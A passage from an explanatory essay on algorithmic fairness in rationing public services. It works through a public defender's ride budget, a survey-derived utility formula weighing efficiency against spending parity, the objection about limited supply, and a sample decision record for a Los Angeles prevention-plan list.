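One example is a public defender's office that pays for clients' rides to court. Missing a court date can lead to arrest and jail, but the office cannot afford rides for everyone. It gets the most people to court by helping those who live nearby, because their rides cost less. In Santa Clara County, California, Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the main courthouse than white clients. Using records of court dates from 2017 to 2023, researchers estimated that the most efficient way to spend $50,000 a year would provide $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client. If the office spent the same amount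 per client in both groups, more people would miss court.

The researchers then surveyed 297 Americans, selected by a polling platform to resemble the adult population by sex, age and ethnicity. Respondents read about an invented county with 5,000 Black and 5,000 white clients, where Black clients lived farther from court, and chose among five ways of dividing the money. Most would accept fewer court appearances to spend more on Black clients. The average choice was close to equal spending among both Democrats and Republicans, but views within each party varied so widely that an equal-spending rule would have gone against many people's preferences.

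The method turns such preferences into a formula for the value of a policy, π:

U(π) = E[r] − Σ λ × |E[f in the group] − E[f overall]|

E means an average, and Σ sums over the groups. The benefit, r, can depend on who someone is, what they receive and what happens to them. The agency wants to keep f, here spending per person, similar across groups. The weight λ sets how much a gap matters, and can differ between groups. The agency chooses the highest-value policy whose average cost per person stays within the budget.

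Suppose the most efficient policy in the invented county gets 900 more people to court and spends $7 per white client and $3 per Black client. With equal spending of $5 per client, the increase is 860. Under the efficient policy, each group is $2 from the average, so the gaps add up to $4. Closing them means 40 fewer appearances among 10,000 clients, or 0.004 per client. Equal spending is the better policy if 4λ is more than 0.004, or λ is more than 0.001. A person whose λ is exactly 0.001 would accept 10 fewer appearances to reduce the total gap by $1.

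A λ of zero gives inequality no weight, and a very large λ amounts to a strict parity rule. The method's advantage is that people can choose any value in between, and can see what they would give up for greater equality before they commit to it.

It also requires the agency to know what its help achieves. The Santa Clara example simply assumes that everyone who gets a ride attends court. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose learning this while the programme runs, by trying several kinds of help and gradually favouring those that work. In simulations with 1,000 clients, who could get a ride, a transit voucher or nothing, their two best methods lost less during the learning period than random assignment did. But results can take a long time. In Los Angeles, the office would have to wait for people to return and then see what their plans achieved.

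The survey respondents disagreed on the weights, so someone has to decide whether to use their average, follow the majority or let elected officials choose. The respondents also were not a sample of defendants who needed rides. The method still requires a political judgement, but makes it more visible. It may also face the same legal limits as separate thresholds if the policy uses race to allocate help.

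In the Los Angeles talks, as in this approach, officials compared actual lists and numbers of plans. Without an estimate of how much plans help, the office could not use this formula to calculate the best policy. It could still use recall to describe who goes without a plan, then ask officials and former defendants to choose among several lists, including some that compromise between selecting the highest scores and equalizing recall.

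### The objection about supply

These methods usually take the number of places as fixed. A critic could say that the shortage is the real injustice, and that choosing a metric turns a political argument about what people are entitled to into a technical one about how to divide too little. Some of the research supports this view. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that equal spending might not matter if the office could give everyone a ride, and that discouraging judges from issuing arrest warrants for missed court dates might be a simpler way to reduce jail time. The CESTTRR team says that a fairer score does not create more housing.

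Rationing continues while people argue about the budget. If the office has time for 150 plans, somebody will get them, and if it refuses to choose a metric, the highest scores or staff habits will determine who does. This is a convincing reason to choose a metric, but not to stop arguing about the budget, because a carefully balanced list can make a shortage look acceptable.

An agency can guard against this by including a larger programme among its options, as Rodolfa and colleagues did, and by publishing how many people go without. In Los Angeles, more than 99% of the people who returned would have had no plan under any of the options. The office could also consider giving everyone who returns a right to a plan. It would then not need to predict who will return, but it would need far more staff and enough time between booking and resolution to write the plans.

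### A decision record for Los Angeles

An agency should put its decision and reasons on one page, so that later staff, auditors and the public can check whether the reasons still hold. The City Attorney's choice is not public, so the record below is written as if the office chose equal recall with 150 plans. Rodolfa and colleagues call for a review if plans do not help people. The other conditions for reopening the choice are suggestions.

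| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Use the unit's limited time efficiently and reduce disparities in criminal justice outcomes |
| Groups | Race and ethnicity, from the office's single field, with a separate figure for people whose group is unknown |
| Target | At least one new jail booking or City Attorney case within six months |
| Metric | Equal recall, because the people harmed are those who return without a plan |
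| Rejected: false positive rate | An unused plan does the person little harm |
| Rejected: false omission rate | A list of 150 can hardly change it |
| Rejected: false negative rate | It is equivalent to recall, but large relative gaps look tiny |
| Rejected: selection rate | It gives people who will not return the same claim as people who will |
| Rejected: recall in proportion to base rates | It gives people in need different chances by race, and is especially hard to defend in court |
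| Accepted cost | About three more unused plans in a half-year, fewer Black people on the list than with the highest scores, and no narrowing of the relative gap between groups |
| Legal check | Separate cut-offs by race would probably fail in a US court, so the office needs legal advice before using them |
| Who decided | The City Attorney's Office, after talks with University of Chicago analysts. The responsible official and the date are not public |
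| Reopen the choice if | Plans do not help, or help one group less than another |
| | Recall differs between groups by more than chance can explain, over several half-years |
| | Fewer than 60% of the people on a list return |
| | The police or a court wants to use the list |
| | The number of places or the law changes |
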